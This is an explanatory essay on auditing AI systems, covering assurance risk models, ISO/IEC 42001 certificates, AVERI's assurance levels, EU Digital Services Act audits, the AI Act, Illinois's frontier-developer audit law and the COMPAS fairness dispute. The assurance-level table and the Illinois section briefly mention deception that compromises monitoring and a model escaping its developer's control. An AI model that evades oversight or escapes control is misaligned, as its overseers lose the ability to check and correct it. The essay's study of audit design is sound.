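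The auditor has to test more records when controls are weaker. If the companies had no effective controls, control risk would be 100% and the maximum detection risk would fall to 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Suppose a material error means that 5% of a company's many applicant records are wrong, and that the auditor recognises every wrong record in a random sample. The chance that a sample of *n* records contains no wrong ones is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor would need 41 records to bring this chance below 12.5%, and 55 to bring it below 6.25%.

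The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, splits detection risk into two factors: the risk that broad checks, such as comparisons of totals, miss an error, and the risk that detailed tests of individual items then miss it too. If the broad checks would miss half of the errors in the example above, the detailed tests could miss up to 25% of those, since 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete mathematical formula, though some auditors find it useful for planning.

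### Why the risks are hard to estimate for AI

Even in ordinary assurance work, the IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. AI makes that judgement harder, first because it is less clear what counts as a material error. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor can tolerate errors of up to $50,000 in an account of $1 million. No comparable convention exists for how far a reported impact ratio may be from the true one, or for how many harmful answers a chatbot may give.

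To estimate inherent risk, an auditor needs to know roughly how often similar systems go wrong. An accountant can draw on long experience with payrolls and inventories, but the auditor of a new AI model may have only a few earlier models to compare it with, and those may have behaved differently.

Control risk raises a similar difficulty. The auditor needs to know what share of dangerous outputs a developer's filters let through. The developer can count the outputs the filters blocked, but calculating the share also requires some other way of finding the ones they missed.

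Detection risk depends on what the auditor samples from. Last year's applicant records form a finite list, so the auditor can draw a random sample and calculate the chance of missing a given error rate. No such list exists of everything people might type into a chatbot. The auditor could sample past conversations, but users trying to get around the safeguards will try things that seldom appear in them, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use may be easy to produce on purpose.

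Multiplying the risks is also unsafe if the company and the auditor share a blind spot. In the example, the 12.5% has to be the auditor's chance of missing an error *that the company's controls have already missed*. Suppose the company tests its hiring tool on data that leaves out older applicants, and the auditor reviews that test without noticing the gap. The auditor will then miss the same age-related faults as the company. If all the remaining errors were of this kind, detection risk would be 100% and audit risk would be 0.80 × 0.50 × 1, or 40%. Indirect verification is particularly prone to this problem because the auditor starts from the company's own tests.

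The formula therefore works best for narrow criteria about records. An auditor can apply it fairly well to the claim that a company correctly calculated last year's impact ratios. Any figures for inherent or detection risk would be close to guesses if the claim were that a general-purpose model will not help anyone build a weapon.

### Certificates for AI management systems

One way to avoid this difficulty is to audit how an organisation manages its AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) classes certification against the standard as third-party conformity assessment, which means that an outside body does it.

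A certificate shows that the certifier found the management system to meet the standard, not that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. The maker of a hiring tool might have a sound procedure for assessing bias, carry it out on schedule and still sell a tool that advances far fewer women than men. Customers should also check the scope stated on the certificate, because an organisation can have just one division certified.

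The value of a certificate also depends on the certifier. In July 2025, ISO (2025) and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and is meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that certifiers' staff have to meet specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from the Estonian standards body, names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI presents special challenges.

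These rules should make certificates from different bodies more consistent, but they do not widen what a certificate covers. Even a very competent certifier can only certify that the organisation has the required management system. A customer who wants to know how the hiring tool treats women needs test results, and preferably an opinion on them.

### Graded assurance for frontier developers

In January 2026 a new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposed a more ambitious scheme for the developers of the most capable AI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had launched the institute. The proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems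 no more than a year behind the state of the art. It calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to assess their practices against company policies, regulations and the industry's best practice.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. In the table, "grey-box" access means partial access to a system's internals, such as the scores a model gives to possible next words. "White-box" access means being able to inspect and run the internals, including code and model weights. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

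| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
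| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification technology allows | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

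Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting company secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

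The higher levels examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally. A developer might switch on a new tool or relax a filter after the audit, so that the finding no longer describes the product. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. Good security on the public service does little good if a thief can copy the model weights from an internal server.

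The levels also differ in how far auditors trust the company. At AAL-1 they take most of what it tells them at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on direct evidence and repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which partly addresses the concern about indirect verification. At AAL-4 they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars had software that cut emissions when it detected a test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

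The scheme's main strength is that each level comes with a statement of what it cannot detect. Saying that a model passed a three-week AAL-1 audit is much more informative than saying it "passed an external audit". Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

A weakness of the AVERI scheme is that it combines confidence and scope in a single number, while ISAE 3000 keeps them separate. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can give reasonable assurance on one narrow statement. In the AVERI scheme, a higher level means greater confidence but also wider scope, a longer engagement and deeper access, so there is no obvious place for a very thorough check of one claim, such as how much computing power a developer used for training. The levels also grade the evidence, not the standard, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer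 follows a safety policy that requires very little. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing needs meaningful standards, but the levels do not provide them.

### Harms that the criteria leave out

Critics object that an auditor with fixed criteria will miss any harm the criteria do not mention. In a review of frontier AI rules, for example, Brundage and colleagues found that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers what they call emergent social phenomena, which include emotional dependence on chatbots and chatbots' facilitation of self-harm. A developer could therefore pass an audit against either law while its product harmed users in these ways.

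Lam and colleagues accept that their framework depends on the law or standard behind it. Overly broad requirements are ineffective, and overly restrictive ones turn the audit into a checklist. Companies may also try to influence the people who write the criteria, or study the published criteria to find the least they have to do.

Without fixed criteria, no one can compare two audits. The IAASB argues that this leaves any conclusion open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding. If one auditor reports that a hiring tool is "acceptable" and another that a rival tool raises "some concerns", a buyer cannot tell whether the tools differ or the auditors just judged them differently. A company could also persuade an auditor to drop an awkward question halfway through the audit without readers ever knowing.

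This reply is right, but it supports *shared* criteria, not just fixed ones. If every auditing firm writes its own criteria, buyers cannot compare the audits, even though each one may be clear. Lam and colleagues note that independent bodies have begun to publish criteria for AI, but industry has not widely adopted any of them.

The completeness test in ISAE 3000 partly addresses the critics' objection, since criteria are unsuitable if they omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. This helps with harms that someone has already thought of. The criteria can also require the company to look for others. For example, Lam and colleagues' criteria for New York City's hiring law require the company to have completed a risk assessment. The auditor can then check whether the assessment was serious, although a company that is bad at spotting risks may still produce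 a well-organized document.

Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors define their own metrics and change the scope when problems emerge. This would catch more problems but make audits somewhat harder to compare. A sensible compromise is to limit the formal opinion to the shared criteria and require auditors to report separately any serious harm they find outside those criteria. The separate findings would carry no assurance, and two auditors might well report different ones, but the people who write the criteria could use them to decide what to add to the next version.

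## Regulatory audits by authorities and under legal mandates

A company can refuse an ethics-based or assurance audit, or narrow its scope so much that little can be found. Regulatory audits take away much of that freedom. In some, a public body uses its legal powers to inspect a system and chooses its own targets and questions. In others, a law obliges the company to hire a private auditor. The audit must then cover what the law requires, but the company still selects and pays the auditor.

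### Inspections by public bodies

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom. It can audit an organisation by agreement, or compel an audit by serving an assessment notice. *AI tools in recruitment*, its report from November 2024, covers audits of companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies agreed to be audited, and the report does not name them.

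The ICO took its criteria from data protection law. Its auditors checked, for example, whether the companies collected only the personal data they needed, told candidates how they used it, and assessed the privacy risks. They found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. Some companies had gathered far more data than they needed and kept it indefinitely, without the candidates' knowledge. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

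An outsider who sent invented CVs to these tools would have had little chance of discovering the search filters or the oversized databases. However, the published findings do not show how often any tool advanced women or men, and data protection law does not require companies to calculate those rates. The report also does not name the suppliers, so an employer cannot tell whether its own was in the sample.

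The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the Dutch central government spends money and carries out policy. It has a legal right to the information it needs from ministries, so it does not need their consent. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms, with requirements on governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It then applied the framework to nine government systems in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Six of the nine did not meet all the basic requirements. The police, for instance, did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where crime is likely.

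The court chose the nine systems deliberately, so two-thirds is not an estimate of the failure rate across government. Its later survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered more systems in less depth. Government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the court, but they had listed only about 5% of these in the public algorithm register and had not assessed the risks of more than half.

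The Court of Audit reports to parliament, which can press the minister to act, but it cannot fine a ministry or switch off its algorithm. The ICO can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It did not need to compel the recruitment companies, but they probably agreed more readily because they knew it could.

### Mandated audits under the Digital Services Act

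The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on private auditors. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them. It designated ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The three have until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

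Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest and have proven expertise in risk management and the technical competence to audit algorithms. The fee cannot depend on the result. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give access to all relevant premises and data, including data about algorithmic systems, as Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

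The Commission added detailed rules in a delegated regulation. Auditors must provide reasonable assurance, the higher of the two assurance levels in ISAE 3000, and reach a separate conclusion on each obligation.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied with the obligation |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not change the conclusion |
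| Negative | The company did not comply |

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and, where applicable, a timetable for them. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, such as the one Google produces for its five designated services. The report explains how the company will follow the recommendations. The company may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must also publish the audit report and the implementation report, though it can remove confidential information first.

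### The published opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks, but its counts are easy to check against the reports. The 2024 figures below are whole numbers derived from its percentages.

| Overall opinion | 2024 round | 2025 round |
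|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Total reports | 19 | 23 |

*From regulation to reality*, in KPMG's journal *Compact*, gave a slightly different count for the first year, with negative results for 18 of the 19 services. The two reports without an overall opinion probably account for the difference, since they could still contain negative conclusions on particular obligations.

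The overall opinions look worse than the conclusions behind them, because a single negative conclusion normally makes the whole opinion negative. KPMG found that 72% of conclusions on individual obligations in 2024 were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. In 2025 the shares were 79%, 15% and 6%. Suppose a platform has 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one independently. Its chance of failing none is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so roughly 95 out of 100 such platforms would get a negative overall opinion. Comparing two platforms therefore requires reading the individual conclusions.

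The improvement between the two years also needs careful interpretation. The three shares are percentages of only the obligations on which auditors reached a conclusion, so the figures can look better if an auditor stops giving an opinion on a difficult obligation. The auditors were not consistent either. X received no negative conclusion on any obligation in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

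Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. KPMG's method may explain part of the increase. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article, so one fault could count several times.

The obligation that platforms most often failed was Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In the 2025 round, 43% of the reports reached a negative conclusion on it.

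Companies had not yet published all of the third-round documents by 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so a count of audit opinions would be premature. The documents already published show that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

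### Gaps, borrowed criteria and light testing

Researchers who have read the reports are mostly unimpressed. Their most serious complaint is that many auditors gave no opinion on the obligations the Commission was investigating. Holznagel found that EY, one of the large accounting firms, skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok. Both firms skipped the Act's central duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

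The auditors explained that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from an industry group, the European Contact Group, and suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation. The auditors' caution is understandable, but it leaves readers with the least information about the obligations where a breach is most likely. The auditors could have reported what their own evidence showed and warned that the Commission might know more.

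FTI Consulting did give conclusions on such obligations in its first audit of X, and was the only firm in that round to reach negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. Among other things, FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, without considering whether it also created risks. X declined to follow the resulting recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

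Albert asks whether this amounts to audit capture, in which auditors come to depend on the companies they audit. One change of firm does not prove capture, and some other EU audit regimes require companies to rotate auditors. But whatever X's motive, Article 37 allowed it to replace the only auditor that had found against a platform on systemic risk, and the public learned less the following year.

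The audits have also drawn criticism for their criteria. To judge whether Facebook acts "promptly", an auditor has to decide how many hours that allows. Holznagel found that EY usually copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and added Meta's own definition where one existed. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor working this way may end up checking whether the company complies with its own reading of the law. Ethics-based audits have a very similar weakness when the auditee chooses the principles.

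Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law for themselves will sometimes disagree, and considers this useful because it brings more views into the debate over what the law requires. That may help the law develop, but in the meantime it makes audits harder to compare. The better remedy is for the Commission to publish its own benchmarks. It published guidelines on the protection of minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure themselves against them. The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor can use them to challenge a company's definition.

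The audits did make some of the companies' benchmarks public. For Facebook, for example, "without undue delay" meant deciding on a user's complaint within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven infringements in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours within a particular region. Holznagel considers the second threshold surprisingly lenient, a criticism nobody outside the company could have made without the audit report.

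The auditors also did little testing. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that a confirmation had gone out. Its report does not describe any larger trial with different kinds of users and reports. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. The delegated regulation requires tests of these systems only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that years of research and press reports on recommendation algorithms should be enough to raise such doubts.

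Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, reached a similar judgement after comparing first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found that auditors had used inconsistent methods for the same provisions and had examined the AI systems in little technical depth. They also explain why documents are risky evidence. Earlier research they cite found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only compared TikTok's explanations with its documentation could easily have missed this. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the algorithm shows them.

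### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a different procedure, conformity assessment, for "high-risk" AI systems. Before putting a system on the market, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The assessment often involves no outside auditor.

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
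|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if those standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often a notified body |

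A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. For some biometric systems used by the police or immigration authorities, a public authority takes its place. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

In a self-assessment, the maker of a hiring tool checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For a hiring tool, the mark represents only the maker's own conclusion, though a buyer may take it for outside approval. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

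Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, treat this kind of self-assessment as internal auditing and argue that researchers and civil society need to supplement it with their own audits. Self-assessment is practical because the provider knows the system best, and there may be too few qualified notified bodies to assess every hiring tool before release. It also leaves a signed record for public inspectors. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. A provider that breaches its duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

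These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The maker of a hiring tool therefore does not yet have to complete a conformity assessment under the Act.

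### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of the developers of the most capable AI models. The audit requirement applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York use the same two thresholds in their laws but don't require independent audits.

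The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An audit under this law will therefore not cover biased hiring decisions or most everyday harms from chatbots.

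From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its model weights from theft and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies.

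The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, the reports developers must publish when they release a model, and the accuracy of their statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them, although some law firms' summaries describe it as covering the whole act. The auditor also describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The act does not specify a level of assurance or define the possible opinions.

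Suppose a developer commits in its framework to delay the release of any model that scores above 60% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test properly and that its new model scored 55%. This is good evidence that the company kept its commitment, but not that 60% is a safe threshold. If the company had chosen 80%, a model scoring 75% would have passed too. The company can also change its threshold later, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The act lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum for most of them.

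Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the nature of the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Readers will be able to see how thorough the audit was if the redactions leave these parts intact.

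### Whether anyone is qualified to do the work

Before the law passed, NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there were no recognised auditing standards for the safety of frontier models, no licensed auditors and no established methods. Companies would therefore face penalties for failing to do something impossible, it argued. NetChoice also criticised vague provisions in the bill. Some of these, such as a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, are not in the enacted law.

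A column in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), agrees that the profession is missing but supports the law. It was written by people who run an AI assurance company and stand to gain from the demand for audits. The column says that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated framework but have not yet combined this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not normally attest to compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which the column says the law forbids. The law's text is narrower and prohibits a financial interest, so an unpaid research collaboration might be allowed, although it could still affect the auditor's judgement.

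Supporters reply that the law leaves time to prepare. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the industry's argument weak, partly because the audits do not begin until 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has already ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and California has passed laws on their standards and registration. A licence would help buyers find a competent auditor but would not settle what counts as substantial compliance.

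The Digital Services Act is a useful precedent because it also required audits before anyone had agreed on how to do them. All 19 of the first services published an audit report, which counts against NetChoice's claim that such a duty is impossible to meet. But the quality of those reports supports a milder version of the objection. Without settled benchmarks, most auditors kept to what they already knew how to check, such as whether a policy existed and whether the paperwork matched it. The first Illinois audits will probably be limited in the same way unless a regulator or standards body decides before 2028 what auditors should test and how much evidence is enough.

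A delay until the profession is ready, as NetChoice proposed, would also be risky, because firms have little reason to train specialists for audits that nobody has to buy. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy lobbying by industry, according to the NYU centre. It seems better to keep the deadline and treat the first year's opinions as provisional.

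### Access, sanctions and enforcement

A legal mandate affects what an auditor can conclude from missing evidence. The AstraZeneca auditors had no power to demand the data that a supplier had failed to provide. X told FTI Consulting that it had carried out a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. FTI could count the missing assessment against X because the law required it and entitled the auditor to see it.

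The penalties for breaching these duties vary widely. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes the first such fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, for a misleading verification badge and shortcomings in advertising transparency. Scott and Jahangir mention a later fine of €550 million against the marketplace AliExpress. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest companies. These companies may worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit than about the penalty.

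Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that regulators could use an audit report to guide their inquiries, and that its findings could serve as evidence in investigations and lawsuits. This gives auditors' work more weight, but it also gives companies a reason to seek narrow, carefully worded reports.

A fine or a lawsuit still depends on an authority willing and able to act. A negative audit opinion does not trigger a penalty by itself, because the Commission reaches its own legal findings. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information by January 2026. These had led to 15 investigations, of which only three had concluded. Albert attributes the slow pace to the complexity of the rules and to the expected backlash from US technology companies and the Trump administration.

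Under the Illinois act, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the audit duty, and private citizens cannot sue. The act creates no counterpart to the PCAOB for AI auditors, so nobody is specifically responsible for checking the quality of audits. The attorney general may not see the whole report, because the act requires developers to send a redacted copy and also allows redactions when further access is requested.

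## Adversarial audits without the owner's consent

Adversarial auditors can start without waiting for a company to agree or a regulator to act. They choose which system to audit, which standard to apply and when to publish, but they have to rely on evidence that outsiders can collect.

### How outsiders collect evidence

A paired test applies the method of the résumé experiments to software. The auditor submits two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. If the tool consistently treats the two names differently, the name must be the reason. Some systems give different answers to the same input, so a careful auditor also submits identical pairs to measure how much the outputs vary by chance. The method fails where nobody can submit an invented case. For example, an auditor cannot have a court score a made-up defendant.

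In a scraping audit, a program loads web pages and saves what they display, such as the order of search results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends scraping for descriptive findings, such as the share of results that contain a certain term. Each site needs its own program, and a small change to the page layout can break it. Some companies offer a programmatic interface (an API) that is easier to use, but they decide which data it provides.

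Automated test accounts, or "sock puppets", are programs that pose as users. An auditor might have one account watch cooking videos and another watch videos about dieting, then record what the platform recommends to each. The auditor controls everything the accounts do, which makes it easier to link a recommendation to earlier behaviour. But as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the accounts are at best a proxy for real people. If a test account reaches harmful videos within an hour, the auditor cannot infer from this how many teenagers do.

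Real users can donate their data, often through a browser extension that records what a site shows them. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Citizen Browser, which the news outlet The Markup used to investigate targeted advertising on Facebook. Donated data show what actual people see, but the volunteers may not resemble other users. They also differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why two of them saw different advertisements. As of 2021, researchers had demonstrated the method only on desktop computers, which left out what people saw on their phones.

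Auditors can use legal requests to obtain data that no website displays. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. An audit group can ask many people to request their data and then pool the replies. The OpenSCHUFA campaign did this in Germany in 2018 with records from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. The replies arrive slowly and in awkward formats, cover only the people who asked, and may give a person's score without showing how the company calculated it.

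Public bodies also hold records that outsiders can use. The Eticas Foundation could not obtain the database behind VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, so it used a public record of homicide victims. It also reached women who had suffered such violence with the help of the Ana Bella Foundation. Records of deaths can reveal cases in which the tool underestimated the danger, but not how often its assessments were right.

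### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Public records also made the best-known adversarial audit possible. COMPAS uses a questionnaire to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared these scores with what defendants in Broward County, Florida, later did.

The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept those scored before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases at random, they found wrong matches in 3.75%. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years, and treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". The main comparison covered 7,214 people, including these two groups:

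| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate:** share of non-reoffenders scored higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate:** share of reoffenders scored low | 28% | 48% |
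| **Predictive value:** share of those scored higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were more likely than black reoffenders to get a low one.

Northpointe (later renamed equivant), which sold COMPAS, reanalysed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It judged COMPAS by predictive parity, which requires a higher-risk score to mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard, with predictive values of 63% and 59% for the two racial groups.

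ProPublica and the company were answering different questions. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to label them higher-risk anyway. ProPublica argued in its reply to the company that the results look very different from the defendant's position.

### Why both sides could be right

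A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that 500 out of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 400 out of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

In the first group, the tool correctly labels 300 people. If those are 60% of its labels, it must also wrongly label 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it correctly labels 240 people and wrongly labels 160 of the 600 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 27%. A label is equally reliable in both groups, but a non-reoffender in the first is much more likely to get one.

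The tool could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly labelling another 80 people in the second group. Then only half of its labels there would be correct, and it would fail Northpointe's test.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the dispute. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, and let PPV be the predictive value:

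false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate but different base rates (*p*), their false positive rates must differ unless the predictions are perfect, in which case PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. In Broward County, the predictions were imperfect, and the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained even with a much higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which critics had complained was too low.

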